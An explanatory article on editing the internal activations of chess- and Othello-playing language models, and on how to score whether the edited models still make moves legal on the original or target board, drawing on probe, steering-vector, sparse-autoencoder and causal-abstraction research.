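# Whether edits to a language model's internal state keep its outputs within the rules of the task

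## Background: language models that play board games, and how their activations are edited

Activation editing changes the numbers that a neural network computes between its input and its output, without changing the input or the trained weights. Researchers apply it to language models, which are networks that continue text one small piece at a time, either to find out what a particular internal quantity does or to control the output. An edit can damage the output as well as redirect it. For example, if someone edits a chess-playing model so that it treats one pawn as gone, the model may propose a reasonable move with another piece, or it may propose a move that is illegal whether the pawn is there or not. Much of the evidence on this comes from small models that play Othello and chess, where a short program can check every move against the rules.

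### From a game record to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, the units into which its designers cut the text. Chess studies use two notations, which lead to quite different tokens. Here is one short opening in both:

- PGN: 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3
- UCI: e2e4 e7e5 g1f3

PGN (Portable Game Notation) records a chess move as a letter for the piece, such as N for a knight, followed by the square where it lands. Pawns have no letter. A reader has to know the position to work out which knight moved. UCI (Universal Chess Interface) gives the starting and landing squares and leaves out the piece.

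In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two models on PGN records with one character per token. Their vocabulary has 32 characters, and the opening above takes 13 tokens, including spaces. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) used UCI records with one square per token. That vocabulary has 72 entries (the 64 squares, the four pieces a pawn can turn into, and four special symbols), and the same opening takes six tokens. For Othello, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used one token for each of the 60 tiles where a player can place a disc, in *Emergent World Representations*.

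The network is trained on millions of such records, without being given a board or a list of rules. Training adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the token that came next at each point in a record.

In *Decoding Chess Mastery*, Davis and Sukthankar set out how a UCI model then produces a move. The user feeds in e2, e4, e7, e5. The network returns one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

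p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The user picks a token from this distribution, such as g1, appends it to the record and runs the network again to get the landing square. A move takes two runs, one for each square. In PGN the same knight move takes three, for N, f and 3. The procedure yields likely moves rather than winning ones, and Davis and Sukthankar note that the strength of the moves depends on how well the players in the record have played so far.

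Softmax never returns exactly zero, so squares that no piece can reach keep some probability, and nothing in the procedure blocks an illegal move. Still, Karvonen's 16-layer model made legal moves 99.8% of the time, and Davis and colleagues report 99.9% for theirs. Memorised games cannot explain this, because in a random sample of 100 games that Karvonen checked, every one had departed from the training data by the tenth turn. Li and colleagues removed one of Othello's four possible opening moves, and with it a quarter of the game tree, from the training set. The model's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time. Because illegal moves are so rare without edits, a jump in illegal moves after an edit is very likely caused by the edit.

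### Activations and the residual stream

A forward pass is one run from input tokens to output probabilities. The network looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token, and a stack of layers then updates these vectors. Karvonen's models have 8 and 16 layers and vectors of 512 numbers. Davis and colleagues trained a model with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position, so a forward pass over T tokens through L layers produces an L × T grid of activations. After the last layer, a linear map turns the vector at the final position into logits.

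Each layer contains an attention step, which moves information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a feed-forward step, which works on each position by itself. Neither step overwrites the vector. The layer takes the current vector x, computes an update and adds it back:

x(next layer) = x(this layer) + update

This running sum is the residual stream, which Karvonen explains in much the same terms in a blog post, *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*.

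The addition makes editing easy. When a researcher adds a vector at a middle layer, it becomes part of the sum, and every later layer processes the whole sum without any marker separating the added part. However, attention can bring in unedited information from earlier token positions, so later layers may partly undo the change. Li and colleagues therefore repeat their edit at every layer from a chosen one upwards, and Karvonen also got his best results by editing several layers.

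### Ways to edit an activation

Most edits have the same simple form:

x′ = x + αv

Here v is a vector of the same length as the activation, and the number α sets how far to push along it. If α is too small the output hardly changes, and if it is too large the model produces nonsense. Activations also differ in length from one layer and token to another, so Davis and colleagues scale the push to fit:

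x′ = x + η · ‖LayerNorm(x)‖ · v/‖v‖

LayerNorm is the standard rescaling that a layer applies to its input, and the double bars denote a vector's length. The length of the edit is therefore a fixed multiple η of the length of the rescaled activation. The researcher still has to find a v that produces the desired effect.

A linear probe is a classifier trained on activations recorded from a finished model. Karvonen trained one for each of the 64 squares, with 13 possible answers: empty, or one of six piece types belonging to either side. Each probe multiplies the activation by a 512 × 13 weight matrix and applies softmax. His best set of probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly. Each column of the matrix has 512 numbers, as many as the activation, so it can serve as the vector v. To remove a pawn from c2, Karvonen subtracts the column for "my pawn on c2" from the activation. *Scaling Effects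 on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis and Sukthankar, 2025) also describes adding a column to place a piece on the board, and summing columns to make several changes at once.

A little arithmetic shows how much this guarantees. If w is the pawn's column, the probe's score for the pawn is w·x before the edit and

w·(x − αw) = w·x − α‖w‖²

after it. The probe's score for the pawn always falls. Whether the model's own later layers respond in the same way is a separate matter, because a probe can pick up information that plays no part in the model's computation. Only the output can settle that.

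Li and colleagues could not use this method at first. On their Othello model, linear probes misjudged more than 20% of tiles, so they trained a small two-layer network as the probe instead. Such a probe has no fixed column to add. They computed a direction afresh for each activation, by gradient descent:

x′ = x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

In this formula, p(x) is the probe's output, B′ is the target board, and the loss L measures the distance between the two. Each step moves the activation towards one that the probe classifies as B′. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later found that linear probes work on Othello after all if the labels are "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white. Karvonen adopted the same labelling for chess.

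**Differences of averages.** A researcher can also do without a classifier. She records activations on two sets of inputs that differ in one respect, averages each set and subtracts:

v = mean(x over set A) − mean(x over set B)

Karvonen did this with activations from turns 25 to 35 of 2,000 high-skill and 2,000 low-skill games, and called the result a skill vector. The method takes little compute, but the vector includes every systematic difference between the two sets. Strong and weak players may well reach different kinds of position by turn 25, and the vector would include that difference too.

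**Activation patching** replaces an activation instead of adding to it. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues run a network on a "clean" board and on a "corrupted" copy with one small change, such as an extra piece. They then copy a single activation from the corrupted run into the clean run and let the forward pass continue. If the output changes a lot, that activation carried information that differs between the two boards and affects the output. Davis and colleagues use "patch" for a variant in which they scale the activation from six tokens later in the same game and add it to the current one.

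**Sparse autoencoder features.** A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features drawn from a large set. In its basic form it computes

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, f lists how active each feature is, and x̂ is the reconstructed activation. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The squared error keeps the reconstruction accurate, while the penalty on f keeps most features at zero. Davis and colleagues, who used a refinement of this design, expanded 768 numbers into 12,288 features. Each feature has its own column d in W_dec, again as long as the activation, so raising a feature by an amount c comes down to x′ = x + cd.

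Researchers hope that a feature will correspond to one recognisable thing, such as a threat to a particular piece. Training an SAE requires no labels, but researchers must then work out which features matter, and there may be no feature for the concept they want to study. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* reports that SAEs give more robust and better separated features of an Othello model than linear probes do, whereas Davis and colleagues got far better board edits in chess from plain probes than from SAEs. Both results could be right, since a feature that helps in interpreting a model may not be useful for changing it.

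### Why board games became the test case

In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) proposed using chess to measure how accurately a language model tracks the situation its text describes. This is hard to measure with ordinary prose because nobody has a complete and agreed account of that situation. A chess record describes a small, deterministic world, and the moves determine the position exactly.

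They also saw that a suitable notation, such as UCI, lets an experimenter test the model with a prompt alone. For example, if the prompt is the record e2e4 e7e5 followed by g1, the model must complete the move with a square that the piece on g1 can legally reach. That piece is a knight, which can go to f3, h3 or e2, the last only because White's first move vacated it. If the prompt ends in f1 instead, the piece is a bishop, which can go to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. Neither prompt names the piece, so to answer correctly across many positions a model needs some record of where the pieces are. Davis and Sukthankar report that the model Toshniwal and colleagues trained predicted legal moves with 97.7% accuracy. Toshniwal and colleagues did not examine how the model represents the board internally. Li and colleagues studied that question in Othello, which has simpler rules than chess but still far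 too many possible games to memorise.

Games also make edits easier to check. A chess program can list the legal moves for any position, including one that never arose in the game, so a researcher who has tried to delete a pawn from a model's internal state can delete it in the program too and compare the model's moves with the legal ones. Davis and colleagues say they chose chess because they can judge whether an edit is correct, whereas in natural language they could often judge only whether the result is plausible. The drawback is that game records are a very narrow kind of language, with a tiny vocabulary and rigid syntax. Researchers also still use chess to test models without examining their internal states. *Tracking World States with Language Models* compares the legal moves available in predicted and actual positions to estimate how well a model has preserved the state of the game.

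### The rules that later examples use

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with two discs of each colour in the centre. Every move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. The game ends when no legal moves remain, and the player with more discs wins.

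On a chessboard, the letters a to h name the columns and the numbers 1 to 8 name the rows, with White starting on rows 1 and 2. A piece may capture an opposing piece by landing on its square, but it may not land on a piece of its own side. Queens, rooks and bishops slide along lines and cannot pass through other pieces, while knights can jump over them. A pawn moves straight ahead one square, or optionally two from its starting square. It captures one square diagonally forward, and it turns into another piece when it reaches the far row. No move may leave the player's own king under attack. Removing a piece from the board therefore makes some moves illegal and others legal.

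### Chess networks that receive the board

Two well-known chess networks in this literature are not language models. One is the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. This network is a transformer that proposes moves. Jenner and colleagues describe its input as 12 grids, one for each piece type of either colour, plus extra information such as castling rights. It treats each of the 64 squares like a token, and every square can attend to every other. The network scores every possible move in a single pass.

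Maia-2 (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) predicts the move a human player of a given strength would choose. Its input is the current position, again as a set of 8×8 grids, and a rating category for each player.

Leela and Maia-2 both have a residual stream, so the tools for editing language models' activations also work on them. Jenner and colleagues patch activations in Leela, and Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, train probes on Maia-2 and amplify SAE features in it. The aims differ, however, because researchers can make these networks respond to a different position by entering it. The two studies instead examine look-ahead and playing strength, respectively. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) varies playing strength without editing activations, by adjusting one input variable in Maia-3, a newer model of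 the same family as Maia-2.

Leela also differs from the move-sequence models in that it sets the logit of every illegal move to minus infinity before the softmax. Its moves are therefore legal on the input board however badly an edit damages the activations, so counting legal moves would not measure the edit's effect. Jenner and colleagues instead measure how much the log odds of the best move fall.

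## What it means for an edited model to keep to the rules

Counting legal moves measures an edit's effect only if the researcher specifies which board the moves have to be legal on. A state edit is meant to change what the model represents as true, so the moves could be checked against either of two boards. The original board is the position reached by the moves in the input. The target board is the position the edit should make the model represent, such as the same position without one pawn. Some moves are legal on only one of these boards, so a report that the model still plays legal moves, without naming the board, could describe a successful edit or one that did nothing.

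### Four conditions

1. The output is well formed, meaning that it has the shape of a move in the notation.
2. The move is legal on the original board.
3. The move is legal on the target board.
4. The target board could itself arise in a real game.

Very strong edits make a model break even the rule about the form of its output. Karvonen got random characters when his edits were too strong, and Davis and colleagues got nonsense at about ten times the strength they settled on.

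Suppose an edit deletes White's e2 pawn from the starting position, and call the result the target board. The output e2e5 is well formed, since it gives a starting square and a landing square, but it is illegal on the original board because no pawn may advance three squares. The output e2e4 is legal on the original board but illegal on the target board, where e2 is empty.

A move can be legal even when the target board is impossible. Suppose the record is e2e4 e7e5 d1h5 b8c6 and an edit deletes Black's pawn on f7. White's queen on h5 now attacks the black king on e8, and it is White's turn. No game can reach this position, because Black's last move would have left the king under attack. White's g1f3 still follows the rules for moving a knight.

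Whether legal play can reach a target position depends on the experimenter's choice of target, not on the model's output. This matters because failure on an impossible board is hard to interpret. The edit may not have worked, or the model may have learned nothing about such boards. Li and colleagues deliberately included both kinds of target in their Othello test, with 1,000 positions that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it cannot. Othello suits such a test because its rule about trapping discs applies to any arrangement of discs. Chess rules, however, depend on each side having a king. Davis and colleagues discard cases where the chosen square is empty, but the exclusions they list would not remove a case in which the model was about to move its king, so an edit could leave a board without a king, which cannot occur in chess.

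The target also has to include more than the contents of the 64 squares, because legal moves depend on whose turn it is and, in chess, on whether castling is still available. An edit that deletes a rook from h1 should therefore also remove the option of castling with it.

A state edit should produce well-formed moves that are legal on the target board. A good edit will sometimes produce moves that are illegal on the original board. In the example, the bishop move f1c4 is illegal while the pawn stands on e2 and legal once the pawn is gone. Behaviour steering changes how the model plays without changing the board, so its moves should be legal on the original board. If an edit meant to make a model play more strongly also makes it move bishops through its own pawns, the edit has damaged something it was not supposed to change. Karvonen therefore checked that his skill edits left more than 98%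 of moves legal.

### Deleting the e2 pawn

White has 20 legal moves in the starting position. The table lists them by piece, before and after the deletion.

| White piece | Legal moves before | Legal moves after |
|---|---|---|
| Seven pawns other than e2 | 14 (one or two squares each) | 14 |
| Pawn on e2 | 2 (e3, e4) | 0 |
| Knight on b1 | 2 (a3, c3) | 2 |
| Knight on g1 | 2 (f3, h3) | 3 (adds e2) |
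| Bishop on f1 | 0 | 5 (e2, d3, c4, b5, a6) |
| Queen on d1 | 0 | 4 (e2, f3, g4, h5) |
| King on e1 | 0 | 1 (e2) |
| Rooks and the bishop on c1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 29 |

Removing White's e2 pawn from the starting position makes two of White's legal moves impossible, leaves 18 and adds 11. Legal play can also reach this target board if the players cooperate. After e2e4 g8f6 d1f3 f6e4 f3e2 e4f6 e2d1 f6g8, every piece is back where it started except the white pawn, which Black's knight has captured, and it is White's turn.

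An edit could score 100% just by making the model stop choosing the e2 pawn. The model would then spread its probability over the other 18 moves, which are all legal on the target board. This score wouldn't show that the model represents e2 as empty, because it would behave the same way if it still represented the pawn there but no longer moved it. The 11 newly legal moves are a stricter test, because a model that still represents the pawn on e2 should treat them as illegal.

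Checking every move on both boards separates the possibilities:

| Move after the edit | Original board | Target board | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| e2e4 | legal | illegal | the edit had too little effect |
| g1f3 | legal | legal | little, since both boards allow it |
| f1c4 | illegal | legal | the model treats e2 as empty |
| d1d5 | illegal | illegal | the edit damaged the model |

Researchers usually publish only the total for each board, but the two totals still give a minimum for the informative kind of move. Write T for the share of moves legal on the target board and O for the share legal on the original board. Moves legal on both boards cancel when one subtracts O from T, so

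T − O ≤ share of moves legal only on the target board

Karvonen reports 92.0% and 85.4% for his edited 16-layer model, which means that at least 6.6% of its moves were legal only because a piece had been deleted. One example he gives is a queen moving from d3 to c2 after the pawn on c2 was deleted. So his model at least sometimes did more than avoid moving the deleted piece.

A model trained on human games favours moves that people play, so we should not expect it to choose the new moves 11 times out of 29. One of them, f1a6, would lose a bishop to a pawn. A possible yardstick is the unedited model's behaviour on a record that leads to the target board, such as the eight-move sequence above. If the unedited model puts a third of its probability on the new moves, an edited model that puts 1% on them does not fully reflect the deletion. The comparison is imperfect because the strange opening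 also suggests that the players are weak, and Karvonen found that his model estimates the players' skill and uses it in predicting moves.

The choice of piece to delete also matters. After d2d4 e7e6 c2c3 f8b4, White's pawn on c3 blocks Black's bishop on b4 from attacking the king on e1. White has 28 legal moves, one of them a capture by that pawn. If an edit deletes the pawn, the king is in check and White has only four legal moves: b1c3, b1d2, c1d2 and d1d2. Only three of the 27 moves that White's other pieces had on the original board are legal on the target board. A model that avoided moving the c3 pawn and chose evenly among those 27 moves would score 11%, compared with 100% in the e2 case. Deleting a piece that shields the king is a much harder test, but an average over thousands of ordinary positions will contain few such cases.

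### Three ways to score the moves

The legal move rate is the share of sampled moves that are legal on a stated board. Karvonen samples five moves for each of 5,000 positions, directly from the model's softmax probabilities. The measure has the strength of testing whole moves, but it counts illegal moves and malformed text alike as failures. In a position with 29 legal moves, it also does not distinguish a model that can produce all of them from one that always plays g1f3. Five samples give only a rough estimate for any single position.

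Davis and colleagues avoid sampling. Their legal move probability mass (LMPM) reads the model's probabilities directly:

LMPM(B) = Σ p(v), summed over every token v that can be part of a legal move on board B

If the model gives 0.9 of its probability to tokens the rules allow, LMPM is 0.9. LMPM covers only one token, but a move in the paper's notation takes at least two. According to the paper's appendices, the edits to Black's pieces used a probe trained for the moment when Black's starting square comes next. LMPM at that moment tests which piece the model chooses to move, but not where the model moves it.

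Two details of their account are hard to reconcile. They list test positions at every fifth token from 5 to 35. Each move takes two tokens, so the model should be predicting a landing square at about half of these positions. But they delete whichever piece stands on the square that the model ranks first, and they say that this square is rarely empty, which would make sense only if the model were predicting starting squares. On either reading, each test scores only one of the two squares that make up a move.

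In the e2 example, White can start a legal move from ten squares on the original board and from 12 on the target board. The additions are d1, e1 and f1. LMPM at the starting square would give full marks to a model that always picks up the bishop on f1 and then places it on g3, which no bishop on f1 can reach. It would also miss the new move g1e2, because g1 was already a legal starting square. A version for whole moves is easy to write down:

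LMPM for whole moves(B) = Σ p(a) × p(b | a), summed over every legal move from a to b on board B

This requires another forward pass for each legal starting square, with the edit still in place. It equals the legal move rate the researcher would get from infinitely many samples. Neither version detects the model that only avoids the e2 pawn.

Li and colleagues compare the N legal moves on the target board with the model's N most probable moves and add up two kinds of error. False positives are illegal moves on the model's list, and false negatives are legal moves missing from it. Because both lists have N entries, each illegal move on the model's list displaces a legal one and adds two to the error. With N = 29, the model that merely avoids the e2 pawn gets 18 moves right. If none of the new moves fills the remaining places, it has 11 false positives and 11 false negatives, for an error of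 22.

This measure suits their setting because an Othello move is a single token, so a ranking of tokens is a ranking of moves, and because they trained their main model on random legal games, which include bad moves as well as good ones. A chess model trained on human games, by contrast, may rank a terrible legal move below a natural-looking illegal one even if it represents the position correctly. But the measure discards the probabilities, so an illegal move with half of the total probability carries the same two-point penalty as one that only just makes the list. The experimenter also helps the model by supplying N, so the model never has to identify how many moves are legal.

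### Allowing for moves that were legal anyway

All three scores need a baseline, because an unedited model already makes many moves that are legal on the target board. A model that chose evenly among the 20 opening moves would score 90% on the e2 target without any edit. An edit that raised this to 92% would have achieved very little.

In the chess experiments the baseline is much lower, since the researchers delete the piece that the model was about to move. Davis and colleagues explain that their model puts about 60% of its probability on its favourite move, and the deletion makes all of this illegal at once. To compare edits across such different starting points, one can compute a recovered share:

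recovered share = (edited score on target board − unedited score on target board) ÷ (unedited score on original board − unedited score on target board)

The denominator is the drop in score when the board changes but the model is not edited, and the numerator is how much of that drop the edit recovers. An edit that does nothing gets 0, and an edit that makes the model as reliable on the target board as it was on the original gets 1. With Karvonen's 16-layer scores, the calculation is (92.0 − 40.5) ÷ (99.9 − 40.5), or 87%. In the even-choice example, where the unedited model scores 100% on the original board, the edit also brings the score on the target board to 92%, but it recovers only 20% of the drop because the score was already 90% without the edit.

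The recovered share is negative if the edited model does worse than the unedited one. It is unstable when the denominator is small, as it would be for a piece that the model hardly ever moves. It also has the same faults as the score used to calculate it, so the model that avoids the e2 pawn still appears to recover everything.

### Changing the model and changing the world

More generally, editing the model and then letting it compute should give the same result as changing the world and then applying the world's rules. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) define this requirement precisely in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*. All three also worked on the Othello study.

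They split a network into an early part f₁, which turns an input into an activation z, and a late part f₂, which turns z into an output. Behind the input there is a world w, and an observation function α produces the input from it. In chess, w is the game being played and α(w) is its written record. The activations contain a world model M if there is a simple function g, such as a linear probe, for which

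g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

where φ(w) is a simplified description of the world. If φ(w) is the board position, the equation says that reading the board from the activation gives the same answer as looking at the board.

The function g must be simple, because otherwise a researcher could choose any function of the activations and call its result the model of the world. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add that a world model counts as *learned* only if no equally simple function can compute it directly from the input, and as *emergent* only if none can compute it from the output. They suggest using a random network as a control where direct comparison is awkward. In a control of this kind, Karvonen found that linear probes classified 74.7% of squares correctly on a randomly initialised 16-layer network, against 99.6% on the trained one. Most squares are easy to guess, but training clearly added information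 about the board in a form that linear probes can read.

None of this shows that the network uses the board it represents, so for a *causal* world model Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require a second equation:

h(f₂(z)) = ψ(g(z))

h extracts some aspect of the output, and ψ predicts that aspect from the world model M alone. In chess, ψ can be the rules, which give a board's legal moves, and h can return the moves the network treats as legal. The network's choice among those moves may depend on other things, such as the players' skill. If M determined the whole output, they would call it causally complete, which they think unlikely for a system as broad as ChatGPT.

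A state edit tests this second equation. The researcher replaces z by z′, chosen so that the probe reads the target board, g(z′) = B′. The equation then demands

h(f₂(z′)) = ψ(B′)

so the moves that the edited network treats as legal should be exactly the legal moves on the target board. In the e2 example that means all 29. The legal move rate checks only one half of this, namely that the moves the network makes belong to the legal set. The count of false positives and false negatives checks the other half as well, which is why it catches the model that avoids the pawn.

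Li, Viégas and Wattenberg recommend testing the second equation on activations that no input produces, which edits will often create. They do not expect the equations to hold exactly in a real network, and they treat a world model that satisfies them only approximately as a partial explanation of the network's behaviour, since a network may combine a board representation with unreliable rules of thumb. They also allow a *local* world model, for which the equations hold on a subset of worlds. A chess model might satisfy them on positions that occur in play but not on impossible ones, and averaging over edits that target both kinds of position would hide this difference.

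### Causal abstraction, and how much freedom the map should have

The theory of causal abstraction makes a similar demand of a whole algorithm rather than a single representation. It treats the network and the algorithm as two causal models and asks whether they respond alike to interventions. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the theory as a basis for interpreting neural networks. In the formulation of *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), a translation from one model to the other is exact if

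translate(solve(network with edit I)) = solve(algorithm with the translated edit)

For chess, the algorithm could compute the contents of each square from the record and then list the legal moves. Setting its variable for e2 to "empty" should have the same effect as the matching edit to the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* points out that exactness does not determine where the network represents each variable. A *constructive* abstraction specifies this by assigning each of the algorithm's variables its own block of network variables and leaving the rest unused.

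The usual experiment is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which the researcher predicts the network's output. For example, they might run the network on the start of a game and on the record e2e4 e7e5, then copy the part of the activation that supposedly encodes e2 from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the network should behave as if the game were at its start with e2 empty, a position where White has 29 legal moves. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such trials in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

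Finding the right part of the activation requires an alignment map, an invertible function that rearranges the activation so that one variable occupies a few coordinates. The researcher applies the map, swaps those coordinates and maps the result back. In distributed alignment search, a common method, she trains the map so that the swaps produce the outputs the algorithm predicts.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this proves too much if the map may be any invertible function. Their theorem says that *any* algorithm for a task can then be aligned perfectly with *any* network that solves the task, under these assumptions:

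- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
- different inputs give different activations at every layer;
- every output is obtainable from some activation at every layer;
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

Intuitively, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the inputs involved in a swap, because no two inputs share an activation. It can then send the swapped activation to one that gives the required answer, because each output has an activation that produces it. The map itself is then carrying out the algorithm, so the match is no evidence of how the network computes.

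Sutter and colleagues also show that such maps can be trained in practice. In one task, a model must complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. They align language models of 31 to 410 million parameters with a simple algorithm that checks the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear map, the alignment is perfect even for randomly initialised models, which cannot do the task. Linear maps come close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model. This seems to favour linear maps, but they admit that they cannot support that intuition with a formal argument. Some linear maps also scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so a linear map may learn some of the task too.

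This objection is weaker against the board edits than against distributed alignment search. Karvonen trained his probes to read the board, not to make the edited network play legal moves. He fixed the direction of his edit before he looked at the moves, so he could tune little more than the layers and the strength. Even that much freedom can raise a score. When he tried a range of strengths on each position and looked for one that gave legal moves, the success rate rose to about 98%. He rightly presents this as an estimate of the upper bound, because picking the strength after seeing the result means using the legal-move checker to steer the model.

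Restricting the maps to linear ones reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps imitate the variable under study by connecting causally unrelated features. In one of its tasks, a map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Linear maps may also miss features that matter. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly, while *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) replies that nobody has yet shown a pretrained large language model to use a nonlinear representation as a causal variable. Both can be true, because a network can encode a concept without using it. The linear restriction is reasonable for chess and Othello, because linear probes already read the board well in both games.

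Sutter and colleagues found that a flexible map trained on one set of names failed to generalise to another. This suggests a further safeguard for chess edits. A researcher can choose an edit's layers and strength on one set of positions and then test it on others, including deletions that open lines which were closed in every position used for tuning. If the edit works by making the model represent an empty square, it should carry over to those positions, and the researcher can check whether it does by looking at the newly legal moves.

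## Editing the board in Othello models

Li and colleagues were the first to test whether an edited board changes which moves a model treats as legal. Changing the colour of one Othello disc usually makes some moves illegal and others legal, so each test case includes newly legal moves, which an average over chess positions can hide. Their main model had 8 layers and was trained on 20 million games of random moves. Its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of positions. A second model of the same design, trained on about 112,000 championship games, had much weaker results.

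### Flipping one disc

On the main model, Li and colleagues' two-layer probe misread 1.7% of tiles at its best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Each test case then specifies a partial game, one tile and the colour that the tile should take:

1. Run the network on the partial game up to a chosen starting layer.
2. Take the activation at the last move and adjust it by gradient descent until the probe reports the new colour.
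3. Run the next layer, which may partly undo the edit, and adjust its output in the same way.
4. Continue to the last layer and read off the predicted moves.

Edits that started at layer 4, and so covered five layers, gave the fewest errors. Li and colleagues suggest that earlier layers do not yet represent the board reliably, and that starting later leaves too few layers to compute the new moves.

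A successful edit has to change which moves the model treats as legal. For example, Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and White with discs on E4 and D5. If Black opens at E3, this traps the white disc on E4 and turns it black, and White can reply at D3, F3 or F5. If an edit then turns the black disc on E5 white, F5 becomes illegal because it no longer traps anything, C3 and E2 become legal, and D3 and F3 stay legal.

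No game can reach this target board, which has three black discs and two white. A board has five discs only after Black's first move, and that move always leaves four black discs and one white.

### Boards that no game reaches

On 1,000 reachable boards, the edited model averaged 0.12 errors per case, against 2.68 without the edit. On 1,000 unreachable boards, it averaged 0.06, against 2.59. Each illegal move on the model's list adds two to the error, so at least 94% of the reachable cases and at least 97% of the unreachable cases had no mistakes.

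There are few errors without the edit because flipping one disc changes the legality of only about two tiles on average. The edit still removed about 96% of the errors on reachable boards and 98% on unreachable ones.

These figures depend somewhat on the settings. According to an appendix, layer 5 is the best starting layer, and errors on reachable boards range from 0.19 to 0.77 depending on how strongly the procedure holds the other tiles fixed. All of these values are far below 2.68.

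An edit towards a reachable board might succeed by moving the activation close to one that the model produces in some real game, after which the model continues as it would in that game. This can't explain success on unreachable boards, because no real game leads to them. The model must be combining the discs it represents in a way that also works for new arrangements.

A model could also pass this test by using a collection of local rules, without treating the board as a whole. In the example, E2 is legal because of the discs on E3, E4 and E5 alone, and that pattern is common in ordinary games.

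The reachable half of the original test may contain some unreachable boards. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, repeated the edits on a new model and noted that the 2022 code does not guarantee that a flipped board is reachable. They used exhaustive search to tell the two kinds of board apart. Of 1,000 single flips after 20 moves of a real game, 441 led to a board that some game reaches and 555 to a board that no game reaches, and the search ran out of time on the other four. Their edits worked about equally well on both kinds, so the original conclusion holds up.

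Li and colleagues also looked at which discs a prediction depends on. They changed each tile in turn and recorded how far the probability of the model's top move fell. In the model trained on random games, the tiles with a large effect were almost always the ones that made the move legal. When a move trapped discs along two lines, breaking one line did not remove the move from the predictions, which is correct because one line is enough to make a move legal.

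### Replacing gradient descent with one vector

Editing the board doesn't require gradient descent if discs are labeled "mine" or "yours", as Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg did, according to whether they belong to the player about to move. With these labels, a linear probe classified 99.6% of tiles correctly at its best layer, compared with at most 75% when the labels were black and white.

A little algebra explains the difference. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Then

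m = c · t

is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Suppose the model represents m by adding m·u to the activation, where u is a fixed vector for that tile. Turning a black disc white changes c from +1 to −1, and so changes the activation by

−2t · u

Turning a black disc white requires subtracting 2u on Black's turn and adding 2u on White's turn, so no single "white" vector works for both players. Turning "mine" into "yours" requires subtracting 2u on every turn, so one vector is enough.

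The same algebra explains the probe results. To read a disc's colour from m, a probe has to multiply m by t, which no linear probe can do. A two-layer probe can approximate the product if the activation also contains t, as it apparently does. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin trained a similar model and could read the player to move from its activations more than 99% of the time.

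The relative labels also suit the rule about trapping discs, which is the same for both players, so a model that uses "mine" and "yours" needs to learn it only once. The model must still track whose turn it is, which is harder after a player with no legal move has passed, because the record does not mark passes. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that the released model predicts a legal move in 99.94% of positions overall but 98.67% of positions after a pass.

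Nanda and colleagues added the vector for the new state at every layer, without gradient descent. They also erased discs, which Li and colleagues had not tried. The table gives the average number of errors per case.

| Edit | Method | Without edit | With edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, reachable boards | gradient descent (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Flip a disc, unreachable boards | gradient descent (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
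| Flip a disc | one vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | gradient descent (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.11 |
| Erase a disc | one vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The simple edit does as well as the complicated one on flips and better on erasures. Erasing a disc is also a severe test because it almost always produces a board that can't occur in a game. Every Othello move adds exactly one disc, so a board with one missing has the wrong number of discs for the player whose turn it is, unless someone has passed. After these erasures, the model still ranked the legal moves first in at least 99% of cases.

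Nanda and colleagues found another direction, which marks the discs that the last move flipped. Subtracting it for one of those discs should cancel the flip. Errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49, so this edit also works, though less completely.

### Newly legal moves can stay improbable

A model's ranking of moves can be perfect even when its probabilities are badly wrong. In the five-disc example, a model trained on random games should give each of the four legal moves on the target board a probability of about 0.25. An edited model that gave 0.45 each to D3 and F3, which were already legal before the edit, and only 0.04 each to the newly legal C3 and E2 could still make no errors by the ranking measure. It would play a newly legal move only about 8% of the time, rather than about half the time.

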